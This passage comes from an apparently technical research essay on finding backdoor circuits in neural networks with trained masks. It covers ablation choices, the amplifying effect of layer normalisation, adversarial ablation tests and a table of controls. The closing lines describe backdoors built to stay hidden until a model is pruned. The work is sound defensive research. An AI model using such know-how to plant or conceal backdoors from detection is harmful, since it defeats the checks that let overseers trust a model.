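Researchers have found similar problems in language models with a method developed at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which most weights are zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest). They trained masks to find the circuits for 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The masks act on nodes, which are single neurons or channels into or out of a layer. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar quality, and the one for closing strings needed only 12 nodes.

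A later replication, with models trained on simple stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look easy to interpret. But it also found four signs that the circuits do not show how the full model works.

Pruning was able to produce a circuit that solved a nonsense task. The real task is to complete a sentence such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she" to match the name. The nonsense task replaces "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of the answers right. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar result.

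Pruning also removed a step that the full model relies on to choose the pronoun, in which one attention head attends to the name. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The head still worked because the only remaining channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else.

Some nodes had different roles in the pruned and full models. In the pruned model, one node was active on questions and helped to choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the full model, its activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question, so labelling it a question detector based on the pruned model would have been wrong for the full model.

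The fourth problem was generalisation. In another task, a sentence mentions two people, and the model has to choose the pronoun for the first, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The masks were trained only on sentences with one male and one female name. On these sentences, a circuit can answer correctly by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method is a shortcut that always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences and 89% of mixed-gender ones, so it cannot have relied on the shortcut.

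The replication ran the mask search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these had found only the shortcut and got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, which their scores on the training sentences would not have shown.

None of these tasks was a backdoor, but the nonsense task closely resembles one because it links a feature of the input to an unrelated output. This suggests that a mask search could build a backdoor circuit in a model that has no backdoor. Circuit size may help to distinguish a stored backdoor from an invented one, since the behaviour that the model had really learned took 10 nodes and the nonsense task took 30. However, the models were small and unusually sparse, and the ratio could be very different in Llama.

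The results also apply more to isolating a backdoor than to removing one. A removal mask that leaves 99.58% of the neurons on has to preserve normal behaviour, which rules out most misleading results. However, it can still block the attacker's output instead of the response to the trigger. A simple check is to prompt the masked model to write the attacker's sentence without the trigger. If it no longer can, the mask has probably removed neurons needed to write the sentence.

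### Zero and mean ablation

Gao and colleagues replaced the output of each removed node with its average over the training text. The replication mostly set the output to zero instead, because this gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison. In hindsight, using zeros may have made the circuits less faithful. The pronoun task needed about 100 nodes when averages were used, instead of 10.

Mean ablation keeps each removed node's average contribution, so the remaining nodes receive inputs closer to their usual ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even this can produce unrealistic activations, but argue that these should harm performance much more often than they help. That is probably true of a random mask, but the search that produces a trained mask compares many masks and keeps the ones for which unrealistic activations happen to help.

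Another safeguard is to remove the circuit from the full model and leave everything else on. Doing this severely damaged performance on the tasks. That shows the full model needs something in the circuit, but it doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in both networks.

For backdoors, the average used in mean ablation should come from inputs without the trigger. In the backdoored three-neuron network, A and B each have an activation of 1.5 when the trigger square is present and 0 otherwise. If half the images used for the average have the square, mean ablation sets both neurons to 0.75. Together they then contribute 1.5 on every image, so the network classifies every plain stop sign as a speed limit sign.

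The choice of ablation can reverse a result. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tests a circuit for refusing harmful requests. When patched activations replaced the rest of the model, the circuit recovered 85% of the refusal signal. When the rest of the model was removed instead, the signal fell below its usual level for harmless requests, which looks like compliance. An experimenter searching for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests could mistake this for having found it.

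*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises both zero and mean ablation because the pruned circuit may be compensating for unfamiliar inputs. It recommends replacing the removed activations with those from a slightly altered prompt. For a backdoor, the altered prompt could have a fake trigger of equal length in place of the real one. Gao and colleagues object that this misses any part of the circuit that treats the two prompts alike. That is a serious drawback if the goal is to find the whole mechanism, but less so if it is only to find where the model distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one.

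### How layer normalisation amplifies what remains

Transformers repeatedly divide their activations by the activations' overall size, a step called layer normalisation. This keeps the activations in a stable range, but it also amplifies whatever a mask leaves behind.

Suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 to the residual stream in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 3. Everything else in the stream has a length of 4 and lies at right angles to this. The whole stream then has a length of 5, and the signal after normalisation is $3/5 = 0.6$. Now a mask keeps only one of the ten nodes and shrinks everything else to 0.4:

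| | Signal | Everything else | Length of the stream | Signal after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Pruned model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Pruned model, normalisation frozen | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

One node now appears to have the effect of ten. The same amplification could let a slight tendency towards the attacker's output, too weak to matter in the full model, determine what the pruned model outputs. In the last row, the pruned model avoids this amplification by dividing by 5, the length measured in the full model on the same input.

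The replication found that pruning did shrink the residual stream, and that freezing the normalisation made circuits much larger for the same loss. In the task with two names, freezing improved generalisation to same-gender sentences in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, possibly because of unlucky search settings. Freezing the normalisation prevents one way for the mask to create the behaviour, but does not guarantee a faithful circuit.

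Gao and colleagues make another adjustment of this kind after pruning. They rescale and shift the model's final scores to improve its probabilities, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. In a backdoor experiment, this could raise the probability of the attacker's output without the trigger, so the experimenter should report results with and without the adjustment.

### Random and adversarial ablation

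In response to the replication, a researcher who works on decomposing models' weights argued that the underlying problem is switching off everything outside the circuit. A mask that removes many nodes at once can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel, so it can produce almost any result with very few nodes left. The researcher proposed switching off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

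Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, use this idea to split a model's weight matrices into rank-one pieces. They require that every subset that includes the important pieces is enough to reproduce the model's output. Each piece $c$ has an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for a given input, and its mask value is

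$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

An important piece ($g_c = 1$) always stays fully on. An unimportant piece ($g_c = 0$) has mask value $r_c$, which can be anything from fully off to fully on.

The same test works for a backdoor circuit found by a mask:

1. Keep every neuron in the circuit fully on.
2. Give each of the other neurons a random strength between 0 and 1, and measure the ASR. Repeat this many times.
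3. Use gradient steps to find the strengths that change the output most, and measure the ASR again.

In the backdoored version of the five-neuron example, A and B have weights of 1.5, and D and E still have 1.2 and −1.2. The full network gives a stop sign with the square a score of 3.0, and the attack works at any score above 1.

| Always on | Score with the others off | Lowest score with any choice of others |
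|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2: attack works | 0.0: attack fails |
| A | 1.5: attack works | 0.3: attack fails |
| A and B | 3.0: attack works | 1.8: attack works |
| A and D | 2.7: attack works | 1.5: attack works |

An ordinary mask search could return D alone, even though D is also in the clean twin and is not part of the backdoor. The stricter test rejects both D alone and A alone, because in each case the attack fails when E is switched back on. But it accepts A and D together, since D cancels E and leaves A to trigger the attack. The test therefore rules out circuits that work only when certain other components are ablated, but it does not always identify a unique location.

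Random subsets rarely include the worst case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random ablations only, an optimiser could still find ablations that made the output worse than random. But an optimiser that can choose different ablations for each input is too strict a test. Thousands of irrelevant parts each add a little positive or negative noise, so the optimiser could change the output of a good circuit by switching off only the parts with negative noise. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make it use one set of ablation strengths for a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate a decomposition. The noise differs from input to input, so only a systematic flaw will do much damage across the batch.

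Even the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is robust to only a limited amount of optimisation against it. They tested a model with 67 million weights and measured the change in its output by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, so an experimenter should fix the number of steps in advance and use the same number for every circuit.

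They consider it very unlikely that masks trained in earlier work, including those of Csordás and colleagues, would pass such a test, because the training used only the masks themselves as ablations. The masks of Yu and colleagues have the same weakness. Their clean subnetwork in Llama contains nearly the whole refusal circuit but does not refuse, which is close to a failed test unless the few missing neurons explain the lack of refusal.

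### Controls for a backdoor mask

These problems suggest a set of controls. Each repeats the search or the test with one thing changed:

| Control | The mask probably found the backdoor if | The mask may have created the behaviour if |
|---|---|---|
| Same search on a clean twin | it fails or needs a much larger circuit | it finds a circuit of similar size |
| Same search for a made-up trigger | it fails or needs a much larger circuit | it finds a circuit of similar size |
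| Same search on shuffled weights | it fails | it succeeds |
| Several random seeds | the circuits behave like the full model on new inputs | they behave differently from the full model or from each other |
| Mean ablation with frozen normalisation | the circuit still works, or grows only a little | it stops working or grows many times larger |
| Random and adversarial subsets | the ASR stays high | the ASR collapses when some other neurons are on |

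The clean twin is the most informative control because it has nearly everything except the backdoor. The search should use the same trigger, target output, examples and size penalty on both models. A single pair of results can mislead, so the search should be repeated with several size penalties and the ASR plotted against circuit size. If the backdoored model reaches 95% ASR with 1% of its neurons and the twin needs 3%, the difference is evidence of something stored in the weights. If the curves coincide, the mask provides no evidence about where the backdoor is, even though the full model has one.

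A made-up trigger is useful when there is no twin. The experimenter picks a phrase as long as the real trigger and checks that it has no effect on the full model, because backdoored models often respond to unintended triggers. If the search easily finds a circuit that gives the attacker's output after this phrase, the mask may have built the whole behaviour, or it may have connected the new phrase to output machinery that the real backdoor also uses. To help tell these apart, the experimenter can keep the real trigger and search for a circuit that gives a different output. If that circuit has to be much larger, the machinery for the attacker's output was probably already in place.

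Shuffling should move individual weights within each matrix, because reordering whole neurons consistently would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Shuffled weights keep their sizes and signs but lose the structure produced by training, so any circuit found among them can only come from the search. Failing to find a circuit is weaker evidence, because a language model with shuffled weights cannot write sentences at all. This control is most useful for small image networks and for masks over single weights, where the results on random networks show that the risk is greatest.

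Running several seeds tests whether the masks select the same neurons more often than chance. They may not, even if every circuit works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness and defines its strong form as two circuits that both nearly match the full model's performance but share few connections. Low overlap does not prove that the masks are wrong, because a backdoor with several backup routes would also produce it.

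Another check is whether the circuits behave like the full model on inputs unlike those used to train the mask. For example, the mask's training prompts could all begin with the trigger, while the test prompts have it in the middle, misspelled or replaced by a near-trigger phrase. A faithful circuit should fail where the full model fails. If the circuit responds to a misspelled trigger and the full model does not, the circuit probably detects the trigger in a different way.

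Many studies instead compare a circuit with random subnetworks of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random subnetworks, and every circuit beats all of its random counterparts. Removing the circuits also reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. The random comparison shows that an arbitrary subnetwork of the same size does not perform as well as the circuit. But a trained mask has an advantage over random subnetworks because it is the best of a vast number of candidates, so the circuit for the nonsense task would presumably have beaten them as well.

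Most of these controls are practical to run. Yu and colleagues needed about half an hour to train a pair of masks, so ten more searches would take about five hours. Training the twin is likely to take longer.

An attacker can also plant a behaviour that appears only after pruning. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) built backdoors with an average attack success rate below 5% in the full model and above 95% once a user prunes it.
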